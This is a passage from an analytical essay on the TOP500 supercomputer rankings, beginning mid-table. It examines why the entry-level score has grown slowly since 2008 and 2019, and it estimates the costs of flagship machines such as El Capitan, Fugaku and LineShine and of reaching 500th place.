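| Growth measured from | Entry level then | Growth per year | Further years for LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 0.286 Pflop/s | 1.25 | 30 |
| June 2018 | 0.716 Pflop/s | 1.18 | 40 |
| June 2019 | 1.022 Pflop/s | 1.15 | 48 |
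| June 2020 | 1.23 Pflop/s | 1.14 | 51 |
| Nov 2020 | 1.32 Pflop/s | 1.14 | 52 |
| June 2021 | 1.52 Pflop/s | 1.12 | 57 |
| Nov 2025 | 2.57 Pflop/s | 1.11 | 63 |
| June 2026 | 2.662 Pflop/s | 1.18 | 39 |

The two figures for 2020 come from TOP500 (2020). Starting in November 2020 instead of June 2021 shortens the wait by more than five years, because the entry level rose 15 percent between those two lists. The June 2021 level is a high starting point, so growth since then looks slightly slower.

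The first two rows include some of the faster growth before mid-2019, so they probably understate the wait if the present pace continues. The last two cover a year or less, which is too short to support much of a conclusion. The remaining four give 48 to 57 years, a fairer result than 57 alone. Every row gives at least 30 years, three times the figure at the old growth rate.

Small errors in the growth rate matter so much because the formula divides by ln(g), which is close to zero when growth is slow. LineShine's wait is 64 years if g is 1.11 and 54 years if g is 1.13. The same change around the old rate, from 1.90 to 1.92, shortens the wait by only two months, so in the 1990s a rough growth rate was enough for a good estimate of the lag.

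Single years are a particularly poor guide because the entry level moves unevenly. It rose 25 percent between the two lists of 2015, from 164 to 204.3 Tflop/s (Burt, 2015, *Supercomputing Trends*). The Next Platform (2021) calculated a rise of 23.6 percent over the year to June 2021, about twice the annual rate that followed.

The formula was most misleading in 2008, just as the long slowdown was starting. Quad-core processors, which run Linpack very well, spread quickly through the list that year. The entry level grew by a factor of 2.14, from 5.9 Tflop/s in November 2007 to 12.64 Tflop/s in November 2008. At that rate, the formula would have given about six years for the 500th system to match Roadrunner's improved score of 1.105 Pflop/s, but it took 11.

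## Why the bottom of the list has slowed

Performance at the bottom of the list grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until around 2008, then by 1.55 a year until 2019, and by about 1.12 a year after that. The first slowdown happened because new machines gained processors much more slowly than before. The second happened because far fewer new machines appeared on the list, partly because owners kept old machines longer and partly because many owners of new machines did not submit them. Demand for AI chips probably made the second slowdown worse, but came too late to have started it.

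### Machines stopped getting much bigger

A new supercomputer can beat an old one by having faster processors or by having more of them. Until about 2005, processors got faster largely through Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. Suppose a chipmaker shrinks a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor of 1.4. The transistor then takes up half the area and can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power consumption is proportional to

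capacitance × voltage² × switching rate.

Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and voltage squared by a factor of 2, while the switching rate rises by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor therefore uses half as much power. Twice as many fit on the chip, so the chip does about 2.8 times as much work for the same power.

This stopped working because voltage could not keep falling. At very low voltages, a transistor doesn't switch off properly and leaks current. If the voltage stays the same, a smaller transistor that switches 1.4 times as often uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat. Chipmakers therefore held clock speeds roughly constant and used the extra transistors to add cores, each of which can run its own instructions. LineShine's processors have 304 cores each and run at 1.55 GHz, less than half the clock speed of the fastest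 desktop processors of 2005.

Growth in speed per processor did not slow in 2008, which is evidence against the end of Dennard scaling as the cause of that year's slowdown. Strohmaier and colleagues split the growth of new systems into the number of processors and the speed of each. They counted whatever fits into one socket on the circuit board as one processor, regardless of how many cores it has.

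| Growth per year | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per system | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Speed per processor | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| The two multiplied | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| Observed growth of the 500th score | 1.91 | 1.55 |

Extra cores made up for the stagnant speed of each core, so speed per processor kept growing at the same rate. The whole slowdown came from slower growth in the number of processors per machine. At the earlier growth factor of 1.29 a year, the average new machine would have 13 times as many processors after a decade, compared with twice as many at the later factor of 1.07.

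The sample leaves out machines with vector processors or accelerators (chips such as graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic), and it describes the average new system rather than the 500th. Still, multiplying the two factors gives almost exactly the growth seen at the bottom of the list, which is good evidence that they account for that growth up to 2015.

They don't show why machines stopped growing. Feldman suggested that electricity was the limit, though he also wrote that the slowdown had no definitive cause. The largest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017. A center that reaches the limit of its power supply has to build a bigger facility, wait for more efficient chips or rent computing from a cloud company. If electricity was the limit, the end of Dennard scaling did contribute, because it made each increase in speed require more power.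 But Feldman noted that power use had risen less in the middle of the list than at the top, so the argument is weaker for smaller machines.

It is weaker still today. KAIROS, a machine at the University of Toulouse, ranked 446th in June 2026 with 3.05 Pflop/s and drew only 46 kilowatts, according to TOP500. It has the same design as JUPITER, the German machine in fifth place, which has 5,884 nodes (the separate computers that make up a cluster), according to Lockwood's *ISC'25 recap* (2025). Judging by their core counts, KAIROS has 16 such nodes. Its score would also have been enough for the November list. KAIROS is the most energy-efficient machine in the ranking, but even a machine only as efficient as Japan's Fugaku, which is about a fifth as efficient, would need less than 200 kilowatts to reach the November entry level.

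A university can therefore get onto the TOP500 with 16 nodes. The technology to raise the entry level much faster exists, so the recent slowdown must have more to do with how many organizations buy such machines and submit them.

### Fewer new machines join each list

The entry level rises when new or upgraded machines push old ones off the list. If 27 machines join and only the bottom 27 leave, the system that was 473rd becomes the 500th. In June 2026 the 452nd system scored 2.99 Pflop/s and the 500th scored 2.66, so the 473rd scored about 2.84. In November exactly 27 systems joined, and the entry level was 2.857, very close to the level predicted from the number of newcomers.

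The number of new systems on each list has fallen sharply. It averaged about 190 until 2012, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. In 2018 more than a quarter of each list was new, according to ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023). On the November 2023 list, ServeTheHome found that 9 of the top 25 systems were new but only 8 percent of the other 475, which makes about 47 in all. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* counted 45 in November 2025. The November 2026 list had 27, which TOP500 described as the lowest number ever by a wide margin.

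| List | New systems | Average stay if that rate continued |
|---|---|---|
| Average until 2012 | about 190 | 1.3 years |
| 2018 | over 125 | under 2 years |
| November 2023 | about 47 | 5.3 years |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5.6 years |
| November 2026 | 27 | 9.3 years |

The last column shows the average stay in years, calculated by dividing 500 places by the number of newcomers to get the stay in lists, then halving the result. The final row is based on a single list and may be unusual.

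Turnover has a large effect on the lag. Interpolating between scores on the June 2026 list gives about 220 systems faster than the K computer's first winning score of 8.16 Pflop/s. About 280 more must join them before the 500th system exceeds that score. Even if every newcomer beat that score and none of the 220 retired, this would take more than five years at 27 newcomers per list, compared with one year at 190.

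Owners also keep their machines longer. The average age of a listed system was once 1.26 years. Feldman reported in 2017 that the average time a system spent on the list had tripled since 2008 and was about double the historical average. Strohmaier linked the slowdown since 2013 to owners using their systems about twice as long. Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing in England, estimated in ITPro's *The long goodnight* that big computers on the TOP500 are now five or even six years old on average. He may not have calculated this from the full list, but it fits a turnover of about 45 systems.

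McIntosh-Smith attributed the change to slower improvement in chips. About ten years earlier, a center would replace its machine roughly every three years, because by then new chips could do much more with the same space and power. Now a three-year-old machine is still competitive. Summit, for example, ran from June 2018 until November 2024.

Some of the fall in turnover is an effect of the slowdown rather than a cause. When the entry level rises slowly, an old machine stays on the list longer even if its owner's plans haven't changed. A center that keeps its machine for six years instead of three also submits half as many new ones, which slows the rise of the entry level further.

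Falling turnover cannot explain the first slowdown, because turnover still averaged 190 until 2012, while growth at the bottom had dropped to 1.55 by 2008. It fits the second slowdown much better. Growth stayed near 1.55 until 2019, when turnover was probably still above 100. The number of newcomers fell in 2020, which people in the industry blamed on the pandemic, but it had not recovered by 2023 and has since fallen further.

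### Many owners do not submit their machines

Machines missing from the list keep its entry level lower, and the effect depends more on how many are missing than on how fast they are. An AI cluster a thousand times as fast as the 500th system would take only one place, just as KAIROS does. Leaving out a few giant clusters therefore has almost no effect on the bottom of the list, whereas leaving out several hundred medium-sized ones would lower the entry level substantially.

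Some AI and cloud companies do submit. Microsoft's Eagle is seventh with 561 Pflop/s. Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's AI supercomputers in 2025, found several smaller companies that rent out AI chips among the newcomers to that June's list, including Nebius, Northern Data and the Vietnamese company FPT. FPT's cluster in Japan took 36th place with only 127 nodes. But he saw no entries from larger firms in the same business, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda.

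CoreWeave had just run an AI training benchmark with IBM and Nvidia on Carina, a 624-node cluster, apparently without running HPL. With four Nvidia Blackwell chips per node, Carina had a theoretical FP64 speed of about 100 Pflop/s. Even at 60 percent of that speed on HPL, it would have made the top 50 in November 2026.

According to Lockwood, such results are rare or out of date because companies switch on a large AI cluster in stages. They may run HPL on the first batch of chips, as Microsoft did with Eagle, but then they start training a model and add each new batch to the job as it arrives, so the complete machine is never free for a benchmark. HPL also measures a kind of arithmetic that these companies hardly use, so they have little reason to interrupt paid work for it.

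China's withdrawal has probably affected the bottom of the list more than any other country's, because China had so many machines there. It had 41 percent of all systems in June 2018 and 219 of the 500 a year later. According to TOP500, its total fell from 63 to 46 in the six months to June 2025, and it had added no new machines for two lists in a row.

It is hard to say exactly when China stopped submitting systems. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, dates this to 2016, the year Sunway TaihuLight took first place. That is roughly right for new flagships, but the June 2018 list included an upgraded Tianhe-2, and Chinese companies kept submitting for years afterwards. ServeTheHome's *June 2023 Top500 Grasping with Relevance at ISC 2023* (2023) reported that a Chinese manufacturer added enough systems to raise Intel's share of new entries significantly.

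The usual explanation is American sanctions. At the June 2026 conference, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide matching Chinese machines on the TOP500 with institutions on the US Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to them. Lockwood concluded that the United States had in effect used the ranking as a list of targets. The match doesn't prove this, since the US government has cited military work as its reason and would probably have known about the largest centers anyway. Even so, a Chinese center could reasonably prefer not to advertise a new machine.

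LineShine's appearance has not reversed the trend so far. Lockwood heard that its designers had to fight officials for permission to submit, and TOP500 reported no other large Chinese system in November 2026. ServerNews describes one notable Chinese newcomer on that list, a China Telecom cloud system that uses Chinese processors and accelerators.

Many of the Chinese systems that disappeared were not research machines. ServeTheHome uses "stuffing" to mean a manufacturer's practice of filling the list with entries. Typically, the manufacturer runs HPL on batches of standard servers for internet or cloud companies and enters each batch as a supercomputer. In June 2018, four Chinese manufacturers (Lenovo, Inspur, Sugon and Huawei) had supplied 254 of the 500 systems, according to Strohmaier's slides. Not all of these were ordinary company clusters, and Lenovo also sold many machines abroad,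 but four manufacturers with that many entries could still have a large effect on the lower ranks.

Stuffing makes the slowdown look sharper than it was. While manufacturers were entering these clusters in bulk, they raised the entry level faster than the spread of scientific computing alone would have. When they stopped, this extra growth disappeared. The machines may well have remained, or faster ones may have replaced them at the same sites, without anyone running HPL on them.

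A few American centers also don't submit their machines to the list. The best known is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which boycotts it, according to The Next Platform. Each center can have only a few machines, so their absence hardly affects the entry level.

### AI companies compete for chips

*China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the record low turnover of November 2026 to AI data centers buying up new hardware. This is plausible because AI companies and research centers buy many of the same chips, and AI companies have much more money.

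Lockwood's account of the June 2025 list offers some support. Nine of the ten largest newcomers used Nvidia's Hopper chips, although AI companies were already running large clusters of the next generation, Blackwell. He thought research centers might end up with whatever the AI industry left over. But he also suggested that Hopper chips might have become cheaper, that Nvidia might still have been working through a backlog, or that some centers might have been slow to get their machines running. He noted that research centers had ordered large systems with Blackwell's successor, Rubin, for delivery at about the same time as AI companies would receive theirs. If those chips arrive on time, a general shortage is a less convincing explanation.

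The demand for AI chips also adds machines to the list. Four of the same ten newcomers belonged to companies that sell AI computing.

The dates are a bigger problem for the idea that AI caused the slowdown. Growth at the bottom had already dropped sharply by mid-2021, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and set off the rush for AI chips. HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024) reported that Strohmaier dated the slowdown in supercomputer performance to 2017. Turnover had fallen from 190 to about 47 by November 2023, so AI demand may explain part of the further fall to 27, but not most of the total decline.

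AI has also led Nvidia to give its recent chips much more speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses and less in FP64. Dongarra lists the theoretical FP64 speeds of three generations. The last column shows the November 2026 entry level divided by the speed of the matrix units.

| Nvidia chip | FP64 matrix units | Ordinary FP64 units | Chips needed for 2.857 Pflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H200) | 67 Tflop/s | 33.5 Tflop/s | 43 |
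| Blackwell (B200) | 40 Tflop/s | 40 Tflop/s | 72 |
| Rubin | 33 Tflop/s | 33 Tflop/s | 87 |

HPL spends nearly all its time multiplying matrices, so the speed of a chip's matrix units determines the score. Rubin's matrix units are half as fast as Hopper's, so a center needs twice as many Rubin chips for a given place on the list. Actual machines need more chips than the table shows because none reaches its theoretical speed. Programs that cannot use the matrix units are not slowed by this, since the ordinary units are about as fast in Rubin as in Hopper.

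This is a commercial choice rather than a technical limit. Lockwood calculates that each LineShine processor has a theoretical FP64 speed of 60.3 Tflop/s, nearly twice Rubin's, even though it is a general-purpose processor and not an accelerator.

The drop in FP64 speed explains little of the slowdown so far. On the June 2026 list, 107 systems used Hopper and 62 used the generation before it, while Blackwell had only begun to appear. If Nvidia's customers move to Blackwell and Rubin, the drop will have its effect in the next few years. AMD still makes accelerators with high FP64 speed, but only 32 systems on the June list used its Instinct chips.

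Software may offset some of the loss. A program using the Ozaki scheme cuts each 64-bit number into several short slices, multiplies the slices on the fast low-precision units and adds up the results. This takes more operations, but Blackwell can do over 100 times as many 8-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones. Lockwood expected that new leaders might enter at tens of Eflop/s if the TOP500 ever accepted such results. Owners of small Blackwell clusters could gain just as much, so the entry level would probably jump too.

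### The 100th place is growing faster than the 500th

If the slowdown affected only the smallest machines, scores higher up the list would have kept growing at the old pace. TOP500 publishes June 2025 scores for the 100th and 500th systems, which allows a short comparison.

| List | 100th system | 500th system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 16.59 Pflop/s | 2.44 Pflop/s | 6.8 |
| November 2025 | 18.08 Pflop/s | 2.57 Pflop/s | 7.0 |
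| June 2026 | 21.85 Pflop/s | 2.66 Pflop/s | 8.2 |
| November 2026 | 22.74 Pflop/s | 2.857 Pflop/s | 8.0 |

Over these 17 months, the 100th score grew 25% a year and the 500th grew 12%. At those rates, the 100th score doubles in about three years and the 500th in about six. New systems tend to enter high on the list. In November 2023, for example, over a third of the top 25 systems were new, compared with less than a tenth of the rest.

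The loss of ordinary company clusters could explain some of this difference, because most of them would have ranked well below 100th place. It cannot explain all of the slowdown, because even the 100th score grew more slowly than the whole list did in the years after 2013, when the rate was about 1.41. Longer use of old machines or the absence of larger AI clusters may have slowed the upper part of the list as well.

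Seventeen months is a short period, and the latest list does not fit the pattern. Between June and November 2026, the 500th score rose 7.3 percent, while the 100th rose only 4.1 percent.

### How many missing machines would explain the slowdown

The Next Platform estimated in November 2025 that a machine would need more than 10 Pflop/s to get onto the list if the old trend had continued. The actual entry level was 2.57 Pflop/s. Adding enough fast unlisted machines would close this gap. For example, if 250 machines faster than the middle of the list joined at once, the bottom half would drop off and the system in 250th place would become the last. The table estimates how many machines would have to join to raise the entry level to each of several scores from the June 2026 list.

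| Fast unlisted machines added | New entry level in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| none | 2.66 Pflop/s |
| 54 | 3.05 Pflop/s |
| 187 | 4.66 Pflop/s |
| 249 | 6.75 Pflop/s |
| 308 | 9.86 Pflop/s |
| 400 | 21.85 Pflop/s |

Adding about 310 unlisted machines of 10 Pflop/s or more would have put the bottom of the list back on its old trend. Adding about 280 machines faster than 8.16 Pflop/s would have raised the bottom of the list above that speed, ending the K computer's lag.

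ROMEO-2025 in France, the system that scored 9.86 Pflop/s, has the same design as KAIROS and, judging by its core count, only 58 nodes. AI companies, cloud providers and Chinese organizations could easily have 310 unlisted clusters of that size between them. Nobody has published a count, so missing machines might explain all of the gap or only part of it.

The estimate probably overstates how much coverage has changed, because some owners also kept their machines off the list in the 1990s and 2000s. A fair comparison would add those machines too, which would raise the earlier entry levels. It is also unclear how to count a data center that its owner can run as one large cluster or as twenty small ones.

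The 2008 slowdown is more likely to be real than the one after 2019, because turnover was still high and the editors could trace the change to the number of processors in the listed machines. Longer use is a real cause of the later slowdown, since centers that once replaced a machine after three years now wait five or six. The withdrawal of Chinese systems and the absence of AI clusters mostly affect which machines the list covers. AI demand is partly a real cause and partly a matter of coverage. When an AI company buys chips that a university would otherwise have bought, scientific computing slows down and the list has one fewer fast machine, although the world has as many as before.

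The most useful data for separating these causes would come from a fixed group of research centers that have submitted every machine since the 1990s. If the slowest machines in that group have improved as slowly as the 500th system since 2019, the slowdown is real, at least for science. If they have improved at close to the old rate, the apparent slowdown comes from the list's coverage. TOP500's own records might be enough for this test, because each entry names the site.

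Updating the 2015 analysis to include accelerators would show whether new machines are still gaining processors and whether each processor is still getting faster. Shutdown dates would separate machines that owners have retired from those that dropped off the list while still running. Owners of the AI clusters are unlikely to start running HPL, so one would need to count all installations above about 3 Pflop/s another way, perhaps from chip sales and electricity use.

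## What the flagship machines cost

A flagship is a machine built, usually with public money, to rank at or near number one. The latest American ones cost about $600 million each. At the same price per unit of speed, a machine fast enough for 500th place in November 2026 would cost about $1 million. Small buyers pay more per unit of speed, but the price of hardware is still unlikely to be the main reason the 500th system took 15 years to match Tianhe-1A.

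### What the published prices cover

In May 2019, the U.S. Department of Energy (2019) announced a contract with the manufacturer Cray for Frontier, worth more than $600 million "for the system and technology development". Three months later, the department announced a $600 million Cray contract for El Capitan, a machine for nuclear weapons research, without saying how the money was divided (*DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer*, 2019). Both figures are contract values announced years before delivery, not final bills. El Capitan was due in late 2022 but first appeared at number one in November 2024.

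Japan has published much more detail. For its two most recent flagships, the K computer total comes from the Cabinet Office's final evaluation, *スーパーコンピュータ「京」の開発・整備 事後評価結果* (2013), and the Fugaku total comes from the evaluation by MEXT, the science ministry, *情報科学技術に関する研究開発課題の事後評価結果* (2022).

| State spending | K computer | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, including design of the chip and system | ¥79.3 billion | ¥96.1 billion |
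| Building | ¥19.3 billion | reused K's building |
| Application software | ¥12.6 billion | ¥11.5 billion |
| Total | ¥111.1 billion | ¥107.8 billion |

Neither total includes electricity after the machine opened to users. The Fugaku column leaves out about ¥0.2 billion that the ministry does not assign to either the machine or the software. According to the Cabinet Office, the government had expected Fugaku to cost about ¥130 billion, of which the state would pay ¥110 billion, so the machine may have cost more than the table shows.

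Design was a large part of K's cost. Manufacturing accounted for about ¥49 billion, according to a Cabinet Office chart, which leaves some ¥30 billion for design, prototypes and tuning. Some of that probably went toward hardware that was never built, because K was meant to combine two kinds of processor and NEC, which was developing one of them, pulled out in May 2009, before manufacturing began. For Fugaku, Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN developed a new processor, the A64FX, and switched it from a 10-nanometer to a 7-nanometer manufacturing process partway through development.

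A buyer of standard chips also pays for their development, but shares the cost with the manufacturer's other customers. El Capitan's accelerators, made by AMD, are an example. *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) describes HPC7, a machine owned by the Italian oil company Eni, as essentially El Capitan at 30 percent of the size. Every such sale helps AMD recover its development costs, so the price of El Capitan need not cover all of them.

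The older prices are less certain. The IT History Society puts the Earth Simulator project at ¥60 billion, with no breakdown. Press reports at the time gave about $55 million for ASCI Red and $133 million for Roadrunner, though some put Roadrunner nearer $100 million. The Department of Energy bought Summit and a sister machine, Sierra, under a joint $325 million contract, and estimates usually put Summit's share at $200 million.

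No price for LineShine is public. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the chip, network and software in detail but not the cost. Unlock Blockchain, citing China Daily, reported an expected investment of 3 billion yuan ($470.6 million) in a future machine at the Shenzhen center. But that plan dates from when Sunway TaihuLight was number one, at least five years before work on LineShine's hardware started in 2023. The planned machine was also meant to be ten times as fast as TaihuLight, while LineShine is almost 24 times as fast.

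The next table converts yen to dollars at the average exchange rate for the year each machine first ranked number one, and adjusts that year's dollars to 2024 dollars using US consumer prices. For K and Fugaku, it counts only the cost of the machine.

| Machine | Price at the time | In 2024 dollars | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, 1997 | $55 million | $110 million | reported price of the system |
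| Earth Simulator, 2002 | ¥60 billion ($480 million) | $840 million | whole project, no breakdown |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | $133 million | $190 million | reported price of the system |
| K computer, 2011 | ¥79.3 billion ($990 million) | $1,380 million | machine and chip design |
| Summit, 2018 | $200 million | $250 million | estimated share of a joint contract |
| Fugaku, 2020 | ¥96.1 billion ($900 million) | $1,090 million | machine and chip design, state money only |
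| Frontier, 2022 | over $600 million | over $640 million | system and technology development |
| El Capitan, 2024 | $600 million | $600 million | contract value, no breakdown |
| LineShine, 2026 | not published | – | – |

Counting inflation from 2019, when the department signed the contracts, would raise Frontier and El Capitan to about $735 million each.

The dollar figures for the Japanese machines depend heavily on the exchange rate. In 2011 a dollar bought about 80 yen. Tom's Hardware gives the budget for Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, as more than ¥110 billion, or $740 million, which implies about 149 yen to the dollar. At that rate, K would have cost $530 million instead of $990 million and would no longer be the most expensive machine in the table. Comparisons between Japanese machines are therefore more reliable in yen.

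### The price of a Tflop/s

Dividing each price by the machine's Rmax gives the cost of one Tflop/s. For K, Fugaku and several others, the table uses the higher scores they reached after first taking the lead. For ASCI Red, it uses a score from before the upgrade that doubled the machine's speed, because the owner paid separately for the new processors.

| Machine | Rmax | Price per Tflop/s at the time | In 2024 dollars |
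|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 1.068 Tflop/s | $51 million | $101 million |
| Earth Simulator | 35.86 Tflop/s | $13.4 million | $23.3 million |
| Roadrunner | 1,105 Tflop/s | $120,000 | $175,000 |
| K computer | 10,510 Tflop/s | $94,000 | $132,000 |
| Summit | 148,600 Tflop/s | $1,350 | $1,680 |
| Fugaku | 442,000 Tflop/s | $2,030 | $2,460 |
| Frontier | 1,353,000 Tflop/s | $440 | $475 |
| El Capitan | 1,809,000 Tflop/s | $332 | $332 |

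Between ASCI Red and El Capitan, the real price of a Tflop/s fell by a factor of about 300,000. It halved every year and a half on average, but the fall has slowed. Among the American machines, the price fell by a factor of about 1.8 a year from ASCI Red to Roadrunner, 1.6 from Roadrunner to Summit and 1.3 from Summit to El Capitan. The last figure is the least certain because it depends on Summit's share of the joint contract and on the starting year for the inflation adjustment. Other reasonable choices put it as low as 1.2.

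Even so, the price of performance at the top has fallen faster than the 500th score has risen. The entry level grew by a factor of about 1.18 a year from June 2018 to November 2026. If prices had fallen as quickly for small buyers as for flagship buyers, and small buyers' budgets had kept up with inflation, the performance of new small machines would have grown faster than that. This is another sign that the number of machines bought and submitted has held back the entry level, although small buyers' prices may not have fallen as quickly.

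Cost per Tflop/s of Rmax can make a machine designed for other work look like poor value. Fugaku cost more per Tflop/s than Summit, which is two years older, but its designers aimed at nine kinds of scientific program, including drug discovery, earthquake simulation and weather prediction. According to MEXT, those programs ran on average 58 times as fast on Fugaku as on K, whereas Fugaku's Rmax is only 42 times K's. Fugaku and K cost a similar amount in yen, so the cost per unit of speed fell further on those programs than it did when measured by Rmax.

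### Whether flagships keep getting more expensive

The eight prices above only weakly support the idea, often found in newspapers, that each flagship costs more than the one before. A trend line through the inflation-adjusted prices rises by about 4 percent a year, but individual prices swing up and down by factors of four or more, mainly because Japanese and American machines alternate.

Only the three Japanese projects have prices that clearly include the development of a special processor. Leaving them out makes the trend steeper, because two of them were expensive early on. The remaining American prices are $110 million, $190 million, $250 million, $640 million and $600 million, a rise of about 6.5 percent a year.

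Most of the American price increase came between Summit and Frontier, and the price did not rise between Frontier and El Capitan. Part of the increase from Summit to Frontier may come from a difference in what the figures cover, since the Frontier contract also paid for technology development. This can't explain the whole increase unless the El Capitan contract, whose price is not broken down, also included a lot of development work.

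In Japan, by contrast, government spending on each program has stayed nearly the same in yen. The whole program cost ¥111.1 billion for K and ¥107.8 billion for Fugaku, and the budget for FugakuNEXT, due around 2030, is slightly over ¥110 billion. Fugaku did not need a new building, so the machine itself took a larger share of the total than K did.

Larger budgets have accounted for a much larger share of the speed gains in American flagships since 2018 than before. From ASCI Red to Summit, speed doubled about 17 times while the inflation-adjusted price doubled slightly more than once, so almost all of the gain came from a lower price per unit of speed. From Summit to El Capitan, speed doubled 3.6 times and the price doubled 1.3 times, so about a third of the doublings in speed came from spending more money.

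This helps explain why the top of the list has pulled away from the bottom. Everyone with a steady budget benefited when chips improved quickly. As progress slowed, the US government could partly compensate by spending more than twice as much, which few universities could do. The gap between El Capitan and the 500th system therefore partly reflects a difference in budgets, but the budget for a new flagship does not affect the cost of matching an older one.

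### Power and electricity

Running costs have risen with size. A megawatt used continuously for a year is 8,760 megawatt-hours, which costs $876,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table applies that price to every machine so that the costs are comparable, although electricity prices differ between countries and large sites often pay less.

| Machine | Power | Electricity per year | Electricity per Tflop/s per year |
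|---|---|---|---|
| K computer | 12.7 MW | $11 million | $1,060 |
| Fugaku | 29 MW | $25 million | $57 |
| Frontier | 29 MW | $25 million | $19 |
| El Capitan | 29.7 MW | $26 million | $14 |
| LineShine | 42.2 MW | $37 million | $17 |

The power figure for K comes from the Cabinet Office of Japan's *「フラッグシップ２０２０プロジェクト（ポスト「京」の開発）」の事後評価* (2023), and Frontier's comes from Dongarra. El Capitan's is its Rmax divided by the 60.94 Gflop/s per watt that TOP500 reports. These figures don't all measure the same thing. Dongarra gives 36 megawatts for El Capitan, perhaps because he counts more of the installation. At that power, its yearly bill would rise to $32 million. Fugaku's 29 megawatts is a maximum. MEXT expected it to use about 18 megawatts normally, which would cost $16 million a year.

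Over six years of continuous use, El Capitan's electricity would cost between $156 million and $189 million, or a quarter to a third of the contract price. Cooling, repairs and staff add to this. LineShine uses 42 percent more power than El Capitan for 22 percent more speed, so it costs somewhat more to run per unit of work.

The last column shows why machines that once led the list are not worth keeping. Matching K's 10.51 Pflop/s at El Capitan's price per Tflop/s would cost about $3.5 million, less than K's electricity bill for four months. The replacement would need about 170 kilowatts, roughly 1/75 of K's power. Even if a small buyer had to pay three times El Capitan's price per Tflop/s, electricity savings would cover the purchase within a year.

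### What 500th place costs

The entry level in November 2026 was 2.857 Pflop/s, or 2,857 Tflop/s. At El Capitan's $332 per Tflop/s, that comes to

2,857 × $332 ≈ $950,000.

El Capitan is 633 times as fast as the 500th system. It has about 45,000 accelerators, judging by Dongarra's node counts, so a machine of the same design would need about 70 to make the list. Those would take up 18 nodes, or about a seventh of one of El Capitan's 90 cabinets. KAIROS, the French university machine, is about this size, with 16 nodes.

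Electricity is a minor expense for a machine like this. At El Capitan's efficiency, it would draw 47 kilowatts, and the power for a year of continuous use would cost about $41,000.

A speed of 2.857 Pflop/s used to be unaffordable for most institutions. At Roadrunner's price per Tflop/s, it would have cost $344 million in 2008, and at Summit's price it would still have cost $3.8 million in 2018. Many systems near the bottom of the list are several years old, so their owners probably paid much more than the hardware would cost now.

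### Why small buyers pay more

El Capitan's owner paid about $13,000 per accelerator, including the network, cabinets and everything else in the contract. A university buying 70 accelerators could not get that price. Manufacturers give large discounts on orders of tens of thousands of chips, particularly to a government that commits years in advance and helps test a new design. A first-place ranking also gives the manufacturer good advertising that it would not get from 500th place.

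Other costs do not shrink in proportion to the machine. A small cluster still needs login computers, storage, a network, installation and someone to run it. If the room lacks liquid cooling or enough power, the buyer has to pay to add them. Two or three technicians could cost more each year than the electricity. A large center spreads these costs over thousands of nodes.

An entry-level machine would cost $2.8 million at three times El Capitan's price per Tflop/s and $4.7 million at five times. Either amount is a large expense for a university but less than 1 percent of the price of a flagship.

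Many owners also choose hardware with a low HPL score for its price. On the June 2026 list, only 201 of the 500 systems used Nvidia's Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation before Hopper, or AMD's Instinct accelerators. Some others had older or less common accelerators, but much of the list, probably including many low-ranked systems, still ran on ordinary processors.

Machines without accelerators are expensive if HPL performance is all that counts. According to Dongarra, each general-purpose processor in Frontier has a theoretical speed of about 2 Tflop/s, and each accelerator about 53 Tflop/s. Even at those speeds, reaching the November 2026 entry level would take more than 1,400 of the processors but only 54 of the accelerators. Newer processors are faster, but standard ones are still much slower than accelerators on this benchmark.

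An owner may still have good reasons to buy ordinary processors. An accelerator is fast when thousands of its arithmetic units can do the same operation at once. Many scientific programs spend their time fetching data from memory or evaluating conditions that determine the next step, and others must be rewritten to run on accelerators. A university center may serve hundreds of researchers with as many different programs, including old ones whose authors have left. Ordinary processors run nearly all of these without changes.

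Rewriting software can be expensive. Japan's government spent ¥11.5 billion on application software for Fugaku, more than a tenth of its total spending on the machine, even though Fugaku doesn't use accelerators. Most of that money went into both ambitious new science and adapting existing programs, so it isn't a direct estimate for a small center. But a university that saves a million dollars on hardware could easily spend the savings on programmers.

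The price of an entry-level machine depends on the buyer's purpose. Someone who only wants to match Tianhe-1A on HPL can do so for a few million dollars. A center that wants ordinary processors, plenty of memory and large storage may pay several times as much and end up with the same rank, because HPL doesn't measure most of what the extra money buys.

### Affording a machine and owning one

An organization that can afford a fast enough machine may spend the money on something else, rent computing when it needs it, or buy a cluster and never run HPL.

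Companies can also share a supercomputer instead of owning one. The Cabinet Office reported that by October 2022, 308 companies had used Fugaku or other machines in Japan's national network through a public application process. Many could presumably have afforded a small supercomputer, but they did not need one. Fugaku takes up one place on the TOP500 no matter how many companies use it, so sharing spreads access to computing without raising the list's entry level.

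Ending the longest unfinished lag in June 2026 would take about 280 extra machines as fast as the K computer. At El Capitan's price per Tflop/s, they would cost $2.7 million each, or about $760 million in all. At the same price, the roughly 310 extra machines needed to return the bottom of the list to its old trend would cost about $1 billion. Either total is less than the combined cost of Frontier and El Capitan. Small buyers might pay three times as much, but hundreds of institutions would share the cost.

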